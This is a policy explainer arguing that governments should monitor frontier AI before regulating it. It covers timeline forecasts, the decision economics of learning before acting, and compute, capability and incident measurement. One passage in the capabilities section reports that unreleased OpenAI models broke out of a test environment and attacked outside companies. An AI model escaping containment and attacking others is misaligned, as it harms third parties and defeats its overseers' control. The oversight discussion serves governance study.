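# Measurement-first AI policy as a low-regret strategy under timeline uncertainty

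## What is measurement-first AI policy, and what uncertainty does it respond to?

Measurement-first AI policy is the view that governments should start monitoring the most advanced AI systems now, before they know whether or how to regulate them. Governments, or others acting on their behalf, would regularly collect and analyze facts about what the systems can do, how much computing power ("compute") companies use to train and run them, and where people use them. This monitoring sets no limits on what developers may do. Supporters call the policy low-regret because they think it costs little and leaves a government better prepared whether AI transforms society in two years or in thirty.

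Measurement-first AI policy responds to the problem that governments must decide what to build well before they need it. To test AI models competently, a government has to hire scarce specialists, set up secure ways of handling company secrets and pass laws that entitle it to ask questions, all of which takes years. The natural first question is when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. People in the field call forecasts of that date timelines, and in 2026 they range from next year to the middle of the century.

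### How far apart the forecasts are

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, is at the early end of the range of forecasts. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will likely arrive during 2027. A company reaches this milestone when it would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than employ the best human researchers in the world without any AI. The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. The group also estimates a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

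The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record at predicting world events. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. AGI here means a system that does better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Both forecasts assume that most panelists will come to agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the panel's median probability for that was 80%.

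Metaculus, a public forecasting site, falls in between. In July 2026, its listed forecast for the "first general AI system" was October 2032, from about 1,900 people, and its forecast for a "weakly general" one was August 2028. Metaculus defines each by a set of tests that a single system has to pass, and the stricter set includes having a robot assemble a model car.

None of these forecasts is about transformative AI itself, but differences in definition don't explain the whole gap between them. The AI Futures Project's white-collar milestone requires AI that beats the top human experts at virtually all tasks. That is, if anything, a higher bar than the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI, yet the AI Futures Project expects its milestone about two decades sooner.

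Picking the right expert would not resolve the uncertainty either. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that roughly half of the variation in the institute's expert forecasts, across all its questions, came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from the uncertainty each expert expressed about their own answer.

The forecasts also change quickly. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. An automated coder is the point at which a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported slightly earlier dates. By November everyone in the group expected the automated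 researcher in 2027, and the biggest reason was a report by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Three months earlier, even under the group's most aggressive model, the chance of AI causing a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%.

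Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and acknowledge that their modelling may contain errors. METR's estimate is also rough, and METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. But a government that had fitted its plans to the August forecast would have had to rewrite them in November. The episode also gives some support to monitoring, since the forecasters changed their views in response to a measurement.

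Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, AI experts less so, and the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. This gives governments a reason to put somewhat less weight on late dates. But recent accuracy is weak evidence about when society will be transformed, which could depend on obstacles that had not yet arisen in those 18 months. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, an 80,000 Hours review of five kinds of expert, found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years, but that none of the forecasts seemed especially reliable, so they leave open whether AGI is close.

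### From better statistics to "radical optionality"

The proposal that governments monitor AI predates the current debate over AI timelines. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) argued that governments manage the economy with inflation figures and plan roads with traffic counts but had nothing comparable for AI, and that convening experts from time to time was too slow. They define measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, and monitoring as repeating that measurement over time so that changes become visible.

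Whittlestone and Clark's main example is facial recognition. In 2018 an academic project called Gender Shades tested commercial systems and found that they performed unevenly across genders and skin types. IBM updated its system in response, a change that a regulator might otherwise have had to require. The following year the US standards agency NIST tested more than a hundred systems and also found significant disparities. Both projects measured systems at a single point in time. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to run such tests continuously, because companies keep changing their systems after release.

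They want governments to monitor both the AI systems already in use and those on the way. For the latter, they suggest tracking scores on standard research tests, the volume of publications in each field, and the inputs to AI (compute, data, talent and money). Inputs can give the earlier signal. For language models, the compute used in development directly affects how much good or harm the model can do, so a government that knows who is using a lot of it has some idea of who will soon have a powerful system. This kind of early warning is one of six uses they list for monitoring. The others are more routine, such as checking compliance with existing rules, ranking products by fairness and deciding which research to fund.

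They also predicted that if governments built none of this, companies would deploy harmful systems that governments had no tools to address. New systems would surprise policymakers, who would respond with hurried, badly informed laws. Industry would fund its own measurement schemes, designed around commercial interests.

Whittlestone and Clark proposed that governments test what any customer could buy, without seeking privileged access to a company's internal information, though they allowed that companies might share some of it privately where security was at stake. Later versions are less modest in this respect. Whittlestone and Clark also warned that a government might set up a measurement office with no link to the people who make decisions, which would then produce information of no use to them. To avoid this, they suggested starting with small pilot projects, each serving a policy need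 that some part of government already had.

Little in the 2021 paper turns on when transformative AI arrives. Jack Clark made that connection in March 2025, when Clark, in *Import AI 405*, an issue of his newsletter, asked what to do if the shortest timelines were correct. The things he had advocated until then, he wrote, were minimal "no regret" actions, useful whether powerful AI came in 2030, 2035 or 2040. He named four:

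- building up independent organisations that measure and evaluate AI
- more government monitoring of the economy, to make changes caused by AI visible
- investment in chip manufacturing and electricity generation
- better security at the companies developing frontier AI

Only the first two are measurement. Clark set against the list some "regretful" actions, which a government would wish undone if timelines proved long, and one of them was compulsory testing of models before release. Companies were then submitting to such tests voluntarily. For Clark, then, the same test can be harmless or costly depending on whether the company is free to refuse it. (He doubted that the no-regret list would be enough if powerful systems came by 2027.)

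The fullest statement of the case came a year later from two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now while building the capacity to regulate well if they turn out to need it. They rest this on four premises:

1. There is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, or how best to manage them.
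3. A technology this powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. The institutions for that oversight take years to build, so society cannot wait until the systems exist.

The argument depends most on the fourth premise, because a government that could assemble a competent regulator in a month could safely do nothing until the danger was plain. The first premise is a modest claim. In a shorter version of the argument, Bullock (2026) extended the ten years to about fifteen and wrote that even a small chance of transformative AI would be enough. Many forecasters with late timelines would probably accept that much, which is why the argument can be said to hold despite the dispute about timelines.

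Winter and Bullock defend a middle position between leaving AI to the market and writing detailed rules in advance. They argue that a technology of military importance will not stay unregulated, and that a government caught unprepared is likely to regulate clumsily and harshly. They also oppose detailed advance rules, on the grounds that governments predict technology badly. They cite the Audio Home Recording Act, which Congress passed in 1992 to deal with home taping and which the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete.

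Winter and Bullock's recommended policy package starts with information. Reporting requirements would make companies send information to a government agency, and transparency requirements would make them publish it. Reporting can cover trade secrets and dangerous details, while publication lets academics and civil society help with the analysis. Once both requirements are working, independent auditors would check what the companies say. Winter and Bullock also recommend legal protection for employees who disclose serious risks, channels for sharing information between agencies and between allies, and more government testing of models. In the United States, the increase in testing would start with a firm legal basis and more money for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that does this work.

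The rest of the package prepares the government to act on what it learns. It includes hiring more experts than current duties require, security standards to stop foreign governments from stealing models, and legal definitions that an agency can update without a new statute. Until Congress has a federal policy to replace state AI laws, it should not bar states from regulating AI.

"Radical" refers to the budget. Winter and Bullock want governments to spend an almost unlimited amount on such measures, provided the burden on innovation stays negligible. They argue that, given the stakes, even a 5% chance that a measure isn't wasted would justify it many times over. Clark's defence instead relies on the actions being minimal. Winter and Bullock's argument is also loose, because the same arithmetic would justify nearly any programme that might help. It holds only if the programme does no harm,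 which critics who fear giving regulators new tools dispute.

### Where monitoring stops, and what "low-regret" promises

*Radical Optionality* is broader than measurement-first policy, which is roughly its information-gathering part plus the staff to interpret the information. Even that part uses the force of law. A reporting requirement gives a company a new legal duty, and many people would call that regulation. Here, regulation has the narrower sense of limiting what a company may do. A developer that must send a government its safety test results may still release the model whatever they show, but it is regulated in this sense if it must pass the tests before release.

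Winter and Bullock also mention conditional rules, which combine the two. A government writes these rules in advance, and they take effect when a stated condition, or trigger, occurs. The trigger works only with monitoring, but the rule itself is regulation.

Advocates use "no-regret" and "low-regret" loosely, but the terms mean different things. Regret is the difference between the result of the policy a government chose and the result of the best policy in hindsight. A low-regret policy keeps that difference small in every future considered. A no-regret policy must be worth its expense in all of them, which is harder. Winter and Bullock concede that their measures would be mostly redundant if AI progress levels off and transformative systems are clearly not coming. Most of the money would then be wasted, though the loss may be small. So it is safer to call frontier monitoring low-regret.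 The other half of Whittlestone and Clark's proposal, checking the systems that people already use, has a better case for being called no-regret, because biased or unreliable products do harm whether or not transformative systems follow.

### The arrival date and the window for regulation

A timeline is an estimate of when transformative AI will arrive. A government also needs to know how long a new rule could still change the outcome. This window for regulation could close many years before transformative AI arrives, or it could stay open afterwards if the systems remain with a few companies that obey the law.

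The window for policy can close early because the means of building powerful AI spread. Rules for frontier developers are practical while only a handful of companies can afford the chips, because a government can find them all. As chips become more widely available and training gets cheaper, more developers can build powerful AI, and rules aimed at the original handful miss the rest. In the summer of 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, but the governor vetoed it. In January 2025, the Chinese startup DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model, having apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. That figure excludes other development costs, so the comparison makes DeepSeek's model look cheaper than it was. Still, Winter and Bullock judge that the bill's threshold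 would have been more or less obsolete within months, and changing it would have required a new bill.

Political attention can also shift. The Biden administration proposed a rule requiring developers of the most advanced AI systems to report their safety test results and security measures to the Commerce Department. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months, and none of them objected to the basic idea. After the change of administration, President Trump revoked the executive order that the rule depended on, and the government abandoned the rule even though AI had not become less important.

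A long timeline therefore doesn't justify waiting. Someone confident that AGI will come in 2050 still doesn't know whether a legislature will be willing to act in 2030, or whether there will still be only a few companies to regulate. Winter and Bullock warn that if governments start building capacity only when the risks are unmistakable, "the decisive window for proportionate action will likely have closed". The same point can be used to argue against measuring first, since the window could close while governments gather evidence.

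### A claim that could be false

The case for measurement-first AI policy rests on the testable claim that monitoring is worth its cost on every plausible timeline because it improves the choices governments make later. The claim would be false if the costs exceeded the benefits on even one plausible timeline, whether transformative AI arrives in 2027, in 2050 or never. Accurate figures are not enough to make monitoring worthwhile, because at least one possible finding must also lead a government to act differently, and it must arrive while there is still time to act.

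Someone who thinks frontier AI should need a licence now could accept this claim in full, because it leaves open whether monitoring is sufficient or better than regulating today. Winter and Bullock ask people who want stricter rules to back the package on those terms and go on campaigning for the rest.

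## When is it worth paying to learn before deciding?

Economists define the value of information as how much better someone can expect to do by choosing after they learn something than by choosing now. The value is zero if no possible finding would change their choice.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose a government has to decide whether to regulate a new kind of AI system that has a 20% chance of being dangerous. Regulating causes a loss of 10, in whatever unit, and removes any danger completely. Without regulation, a dangerous system causes a loss of 100 and a safe one causes none.

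Without further information, the government compares two expected losses:

- not regulating: 20% × 100 = 20
- regulating: 10

It should regulate and accept the loss of 10. Regulating is the better choice whenever the probability of danger is above 10%, because at 10% the expected harm (10% × 100) equals the loss from the rule.

Now suppose the government can find out for certain whether the system is dangerous. It then regulates only in the 20% of cases where it needs to, and its expected loss falls to 20% × 10 = 2. Perfect information is therefore worth 10 − 2 = 8, and no test can be worth more.

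Real tests make mistakes. Take a test that raises an alarm for 70% of dangerous systems and also, falsely, for 10% of safe ones. If the government regulates when it gets an alarm and holds back when it doesn't, there are four possible outcomes:

| System | Test result | Probability | Loss | Probability × loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous | Alarm | 20% × 70% = 14% | 10 | 1.4 |
| Dangerous | No alarm | 20% × 30% = 6% | 100 | 6.0 |
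| Safe | Alarm | 80% × 10% = 8% | 10 | 0.8 |
| Safe | No alarm | 80% × 90% = 72% | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 8.2, so the test is worth 10 − 8.2 = 1.8, less than a quarter of the value of perfect information. Missed dangers account for 5.4 of the shortfall, because each one costs 90 more than it would with a perfect test and they happen 6% of the time. False alarms account for the remaining 0.8.

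The government also has to check that following the test is its best choice. Regulating is the better choice when the probability of danger is above 10%. After an alarm, that probability is 14/22, or about 64%, so the government should clearly regulate. With no alarm, it is 6/78, or about 7.7%, so the government can choose not to regulate.

A weaker test fails this check. If the test detects only half of dangerous systems, the probability of danger after a negative result is 10/82, or about 12%, which is still high enough that the government should regulate. It should therefore regulate whatever the result, as it would have without a test, so the test is worth nothing. The break-even point is 60% detection. If d is the detection rate and false alarms stay at 10%, the expected loss from following the test is 20.8 − 18d, which equals 10 when d is 0.6. Above that point, each extra percentage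 point of detection is worth 0.18.

In this example, the test prevents no harm, because the government would have regulated without it. The test instead lets the government avoid regulating in the 78% of cases with no alarm (a gain of 7.8), though it misses some dangers (a loss of 6). The benefit is different for a government that starts out less worried. If the chance of danger is 5%, the best choice without the test is to do nothing, at an expected loss of 5. The same test cuts that loss to 2.8 by catching dangers that the government would otherwise have ignored.

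The test is worth most, 5.4, to a government that puts the chance of danger at 10%, where it has no reason to prefer either choice. The test is worth nothing to a government whose decision it couldn't change. Above 25%, the government would adopt a rule even after a negative result, and below about 1.6% it wouldn't adopt one even after an alarm. Someone very worried about AI and someone hardly worried can therefore both be right, given their own estimates, to call the same measurement pointless. This assumes that an alarm comes early enough for a rule to work, since a late alarm is no better than a missed danger.

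### When a choice cannot be undone

In the example the government decides once. Real governments can often decide now or later, and then it matters whether they can reverse a decision. The economists Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry, in *Investment Decisions under Uncertainty* (1974), worked out how this affects the choice. Both considered whether to develop a piece of land when nobody yet knows how much people will value it in its natural state.

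Suppose, again with invented numbers, that damming a valley is worth 12. Leaving it wild is worth either 20 or nothing, with equal probability, depending on how much the next generation cares about wild rivers. The wild valley is worth 10 on average, so an ordinary cost-benefit comparison favours the dam. But if the government will know next year which figure is right, it can wait, then keep the valley if that is worth 20 and build the dam if it isn't. The average result is then half of 20 plus half of 12, which is 16. Waiting is therefore worth 4 more than building now (ignoring a year of lost electricity), and this gain is the option value of leaving the valley alone.

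The ordinary comparison misses the 4 because it treats "leave it wild" as a permanent choice. More generally, Fisher and Hanemann (1986) state in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* that a decision-maker who ignores the prospect of learning more will always understate the case for preserving the land. A government can make this mistake even if it revises its estimates every year, because it may still make each year's choice as if it would never learn anything further.

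Fisher and Hanemann also define option value for any pair of choices, as the value of future information if you take an action minus its value if you don't. In the valley, next year's finding is worth 4 to a government that has left the land wild, since without it the government would have built the dam next year and got 12. The finding is worth nothing to a government that has already built. If engineers could remove the dam and restore the valley for free, the finding would be equally useful either way and the option value would be zero. So uncertainty is a reason to wait only when it will shrink and the choice is hard to reverse.

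The original result covers all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to build a dam. It is less certain to hold when a government can choose how much to do, such as how strict to make a rule. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* presents evidence that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but that it fails when people strongly prefer steady consumption over time.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the same reasoning to business investment in their textbook *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A financial option is the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell something at a fixed price. A company that could open a copper mine is in a similar position, because it can watch the copper price and open the mine only if the price rises far enough. Economists call this a real option because the asset is a mine and not a security. Opening the mine uses up the option,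 so the company should count the lost chance to wait as a cost. It should therefore hold off until it expects the mine to do clearly better than break even.

The option to wait also loses value as its deadline approaches. *Technical Uncertainty in Real Options with Learning* (Al-Aradi, Cartea and Jaimungal, 2018) models an investor who gradually learns how much oil a field holds and must decide by a fixed date whether to develop it. In the model, the value of waiting to learn starts high and falls as the date nears, because little time is left to learn anything.

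### Irreversibility on both sides

Regulating AI now and waiting to learn more can both have effects that a government can't reverse, so uncertainty alone doesn't justify waiting. Companies that spend money complying with a rule, or drop a project because of it, don't get the money or time back if the government repeals it. But some harms that occur while a government waits are permanent, and once a company has published a model for anyone to download, no later rule can recall the copies.

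*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) gives a simple example of how the two compete. A government can end emissions of a pollutant at an unrecoverable cost of $2 billion. Each ton of the pollutant in the environment does $20 of harm a year. In ten years, that figure will change permanently to either $10 or $30, with equal probability. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, adopting the policy today has a net gain of $0.5 billion.

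Yet the government does slightly better by waiting ten years and adopting the policy only if the harm turns out to be $30. Waiting saves $1.330 billion in expected policy costs, because the government pays later and may never have to pay. But it causes $1.243 billion of extra pollution damage, which leaves a net gain of $87 million.

Pindyck then halved the rate at which the pollution disappears, from 2% to 1% a year, and kept the cost of the policy and the uncertainty over the harm the same. The damage from waiting rose to $1.492 billion, and acting at once became better than waiting by $162 million.

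He also increased the uncertainty. With the decay rate back at 2%, he let the future harm be either $0 or $40, which keeps the average at $20. The advantage of waiting rose from $87 million to $506 million, even though the worst case had become worse. A government that waits will adopt the policy in the bad case anyway. It gains by not paying for a policy that turns out to be unnecessary, and that gain is larger when the good case is better. The test in the worked example was valuable for the same reason. His result depends on the average staying fixed. If someone comes to think that AI could do more harm than they had supposed, and sees no new chance of its doing less, their average rises, which favours acting.

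Basei, Ferrari and Rodosthenous (2023), in *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption*, studied a government that learns continuously by watching the cost of pollution fluctuate, without knowing whether the underlying trend is rising or falling. Its best plan is to act once it is confident enough that the trend is rising, and the confidence required rises over time. On average, it should act later when the data are noisier and earlier when the two possible trends lie further apart. "We are too uncertain to regulate" is therefore an incomplete argument, because whether uncertainty favours waiting depends on what kind it is.

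Most of this work treats acting as the step that is hard to reverse, but Fisher and Hanemann examined cases where the irreversible mistake is failing to act. In their example, sewage fills a lake with nutrients, the trout die off, and another species replaces them. The trout may never return, even after the water is clean again. Fisher and Hanemann call a period "critical" if a government that fails to act during it will never find it worthwhile to act later. In AI policy, the critical period is the last period in which regulating is still worthwhile.

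In a critical period, the prospect of learning more is a reason to act at once. A government that controls pollution now can lift the controls if it later learns that the lake was safe, but if it waits and learns that the lake was in danger, it will be too late to use that knowledge. Keeping options open therefore means acting before measuring. When the critical period still lies ahead, Fisher and Hanemann found that the prospect of learning could favor either acting now or waiting, because information that comes before the period can still change the decision. The case for gathering evidence before regulating AI thus depends on the belief that the critical period hasn't yet come, which is also disputed.

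In their analysis, a choice can be effectively irreversible even when it is physically possible to undo, because undoing it may never be worthwhile. They mention a steel mill that its owners could convert into a bowling alley, though doing so may never be profitable. Similarly, a legislature can repeal an AI law at any time, but once companies have paid to comply, repeal may save too little to be worth the effort.

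What a government learns can also depend on what it chooses. If the main uncertainty is about what happens without controls, the government learns more by not imposing them, which weakens the case for acting. If the main uncertainty is about what the controls will do, it learns more by trying them. AI probably involves both kinds of uncertainty. People learn how a system behaves by using it, and nobody knows what a licensing scheme would cost until some government runs one.

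### Regret without probabilities

The worked example depends on the 20% figure, and people who disagree about the dangers of AI won't agree on it. Minimax regret is a rule for choosing without probabilities. For each policy, you find its largest regret across all possible futures. You then choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

The table below applies the rule to the worked example. It assumes that monitoring adds 1 to the loss and that the government regulates only after an alarm. The test is the same as before, detecting 70% of dangerous systems and raising false alarms on 10% of safe ones. In hindsight, the best policy is to regulate if the system is dangerous, at a loss of 10, and to do nothing if it is safe, at no loss.

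| Policy | Regret if dangerous | Regret if safe | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 100 − 10 = 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Monitor | 38 − 10 = 28 | 2 | 28 |
| Regulate now | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The loss of 38 for monitoring consists of 1 for the monitoring itself, 7 for regulating in the 70% of cases with an alarm, and 30 for the harm in the 30% without one. If the system is safe, the loss is 1 for monitoring plus 1 for occasional false alarms.

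By this rule the government should regulate now. Monitoring has the lowest expected loss of the three policies at a 20% chance of danger (9.2, against 10 for regulating and 20 for doing nothing), but its regret is not small in every future, which makes it awkward to call monitoring low-regret. Its regret of 28 is also an average over the test's successes and failures. A government that monitors, gets no alarm and then suffers the harm has a regret of 91, slightly more than if it had done nothing. Monitoring would have the smallest entry in the last column only if the test detected more than 90% of dangers.

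Minimax regret has serious faults. It ignores how likely each future is, so it would favour regulating now even if the chance of danger were one in a million. Adding a policy to the table can also change which of the existing ones ranks best. Few people would want a government to rely on minimax regret alone, but it is a good check on claims that a policy is "low-regret".

The promise also depends on what the government would otherwise have done. In the table, monitoring cuts the largest regret from 90 to 28 for a government that would have done nothing, and adds a regret of only 2 if the system is safe. For a government that would have regulated, monitoring raises the largest regret from 10 to 28. When Winter and Bullock appeal to supporters of stricter rules, they assume that monitoring never replaces a rule. If that holds, the regret from monitoring is limited to its own cost and the losses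 from acting on false alarms. The large regrets come from trusting a negative result and holding back a rule that was needed.

### What makes early spending a real option

Supporters of monitoring often say that it gives a government an option. *What Is Not a Real Option*, by the management scholars Adner and Levinthal (2004), warned companies against using the term too freely. It argued that spending in stages creates an option only if the company can stop when the news is bad. A company that never stops has just paid for a large project in instalments. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, condenses their conditions into three: "a credible right, bounded downside, and a meaningful future exercise decision".

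For a government, the right to act means legal authority to regulate and staff who can use it. That right must also come from the early spending. *Resource Allocation and Firm Boundaries* (2017) makes this point about companies: an early investment is an option only if it gives the company privileged access to later opportunities, beyond what it could get by reacting to news. Monitoring meets this condition if Winter and Bullock are right that competent institutions take years to build.

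Tewari, who works at a venture capital firm, makes a similar comparison in a model of companies adopting AI. A company can deploy a system now, run a small pilot, or wait. Waiting is free and still lets the company see how far the technology has come before it decides. A pilot is better than waiting only when the skills it builds are worth more than it costs, and high uncertainty alone doesn't justify one.

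The same correction applies to monitoring. In the worked example, suppose press reports and voluntary disclosures would already detect 65% of dangers, with the same rate of false alarms. Monitoring that raises detection to 70% is then worth 0.9 instead of 1.8, which is less than its cost of 1.

A bounded cost means that the buyer can lose only the price of the option. Adner and Levinthal doubted that organisations limit their losses this way in practice. Nobody can prove that a project will never succeed, so there is always a case for continuing it for another year. Its manager has a career at stake, and people dislike writing off money they have already spent. At one technology company, staff kept a "death row" of projects that the company had formally recognised as needing to end but repeatedly allowed to continue.

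A monitoring office could survive in the same way, since ten years without an alarm don't prove that the eleventh will be safe. That may be a good reason to keep the office, but it means the cost has no natural limit and keeps growing until transformative AI arrives.

A later decision is real only if someone settles in advance what would justify acting and what would justify stopping. Adner and Levinthal expected companies that really manage projects as options to have formal milestones, tight limits on what each project may pursue, and a record of ending projects early and often. A government would do the equivalent by writing down which finding would lead it to regulate, and which findings, by what date, would lead it to scale back the monitoring.

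Adner and Levinthal acknowledge that a project held to its original criteria may discard discoveries nobody had thought to look for. An office told to watch for one dangerous capability might come across a different one and have no instructions for it. They concluded that the option framework suits investments whose possible results can be listed at the start, such as a factory abroad or a licence to use an invention, much better than it suits open-ended exploration of a new technology.

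Monitoring frontier AI is closer to open-ended exploration, because governments don't yet know everything they should be looking for, and monitoring is partly meant to help them find out. The spending may well be worthwhile, but a government can't calculate its option value in advance.

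## What can a government measure, and how much warning does it give?

A government can measure the compute used to train a frontier AI model, the model's capabilities, and its effects, which become measurable in that order. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) calls the point at which a quantity first becomes measurable its "determination time". A developer can estimate the compute for a training run before it starts, since it has to budget for the run. It can test the model's capabilities only after developing it, and nobody can observe the model's effects until people are using it.

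If developers can't tell until late whether a law covers their model, that limits what the law can require. Suppose a law requires developers to document their training data, but covers only models with many users. A developer might not learn that the law applies to it until months after it has finished with the data.

Bommasani and colleagues also ask how hard a quantity is to measure and whether anyone outside the company can check the figure. New York once let companies decide for themselves whether an AI rule covered them, and many did nothing to show that they complied.

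### Before training: chips, data centres and planned runs

Compute is the easiest of these things to observe in advance because it is physical. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how a government could follow it from the factory to the training run:

- **Chips.** Many steps in the supply chain for advanced AI chips involve only one to three companies in the world. By comparison, each of the goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. A government could give every advanced chip an identification number and keep a register of owners.
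- **Data centres.** Owners would report the largest sites, and cloud companies would report very large jobs that they run for foreign customers.
- **Training runs.** A developer would notify the government before starting a run above a certain size.

An auditor could also look for undeclared training runs. In one proposal that Belfield describes, the auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't solve the puzzle in time may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is being used for.

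Chips and data centres give the longest warning. Belfield thought that by 2030 a company could train a model with 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4. That would take tens of millions of leading chips and about 5 gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people needs. A site of that size takes a long time to build and is hard to hide. Notice of a training run comes later but is more specific. The most capable models take months to train, so a government that hears of a run at the start has months to prepare its tests.

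At this stage, a register of chips shows the government who could train a powerful model, but not whether they are doing it. Data centres also run finished models for customers, which for leading language models often takes much more compute than training did, according to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025). A large new data centre may therefore be for training a large new model or for serving more customers.

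### After training: what the model can do

Governments would prefer to measure capabilities directly, but they use compute as a stand-in because, as Belfield notes, people often learn what a system can do only after its developer has trained or even released it.

Developers test their own models. Independent organisations such as METR also test them, as do government offices such as CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which has no regulatory powers. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the steps, most of which would be the same for a government. The testers connect the model to a harness, software that gives the model tools and manages its attempts at a task. They try it on practice tasks and adjust the harness if the model fails for trivial reasons. Then they run it six times on each task in a larger set, about 1,000 attempts in all. Finally,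 software and human reviewers look for cheating and check whether the model had enough computing budget to finish. The attempts take about a day in theory, but things break, and the whole process takes at least one or two weeks.

The warning from such a test lasts from the day the testers finish until the day the developer releases the model, and the testers may well finish after the release. METR doesn't have the staff to cover every important model. In early September 2026 it still had no time horizon, its main measure of capability, for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

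Even a test before release is too late for some dangers, because developers use their models internally first. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reported that Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 that it had not released by early November. In July, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and attacked outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A government test planned for shortly before those models' release would have come after the attack.

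### After deployment: incidents and the use of AI in AI research

Aviation, medicine and cybersecurity have systems for reporting accidents and near misses, and Bommasani and colleagues propose one for AI. The government would have to decide which events count, what a report must contain, who must file one and who can read it. Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting with a short list of harms and widening it later, because systems with broad definitions have filled up with unimportant reports. Reporting would be mandatory for developers and voluntary for users.

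If the law defines incidents by their results, such as injury or financial loss, the government doesn't have to list the causes in advance, so incident reports can reveal dangers that nobody had thought to test for. Someone has usually been harmed by the time a report arrives, but a report of a near miss or a small accident may still come in time to prevent a large one.

U.S. reporting requirements have gaps. The think tank IFP notes that neither of the main state laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, would have required OpenAI to disclose the July attack. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from the same month, would require developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours and state whether it involved internal use of a model.

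IFP also wants to know how far developers have automated their own research. The information it would like them to publish includes:

- how much compute goes to experiments that AI designed, compared with experiments that people designed
- how large and difficult the tasks are that staff hand over to AI, and how often a person checks the work
- how far the models in use inside the company are ahead of those on sale

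US law requires almost none of this. IFP would leave it voluntary and have Congress require disclosure only of risk management, incidents and the written specifications of how models should behave. A government would then depend on the companies to volunteer the figures that bear most directly on timelines. These figures come late for any one model, because staff have to use it first. But they are an early sign of later models, which arrive sooner when research speeds up.

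### How algorithmic progress wears down a compute threshold

A compute threshold is a number of operations above which a developer has extra duties. The Biden executive order set it at 10^26 operations for training a model, and the EU's AI Act uses 10^25. Both are stand-ins for capability, but the compute needed for a given level of performance keeps falling as researchers find more efficient methods. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite estimates that it falls by a factor of roughly 2 to 6 each year.

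Suppose a government sets a threshold of 10^26 operations because it is worried about what a model of that size can do. If the factor is k, then after n years a developer can match that model with 10^26 / k^n operations. After three years this gives:

- at k = 2, 10^26 / 8, or about 1.3 × 10^25
- at k = 6, 10^26 / 216, or about 4.6 × 10^23

A developer can now build the capability that worried the government with between an eighth and a two-hundredth of the original compute, and does not have to report it. If the compute required has fallen at the faster rate, it is also well below the EU's threshold.

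Meanwhile, the training compute of frontier models has grown by 4 to 5 times a year. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of 64 to 125 in three years, and the threshold would cover many models that are no longer exceptional for their size. The government can lower the threshold to keep covering models with the capability that led it to act, which would bring in more and smaller developers each year. Or it can raise the threshold to keep the rule aimed at a few leading companies, as Belfield expected governments to do, but the rule would then no longer track that capability.

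Bommasani and colleagues list other weaknesses of training compute as a measure. It differs greatly between text models and image models. It leaves out the compute a model uses to reason when answering a question, which increasingly affects how well the model does. It is also hard to count when a developer trains one model on the output of another, and it does not indicate how many people will use the model or for what.

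They still rate compute well for measurability, because accepted methods exist for counting it and the companies that run data centres can check a developer's figure. They conclude that a government should use a compute threshold, if at all, as an easy first filter to pick out models worth testing. They also want governments to be able to update the threshold and replace compute with another metric. The EU's law partly allows this, since it lets the regulator also consider test results and the number of business users.

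### METR's time horizon, and why it stopped giving firm readings

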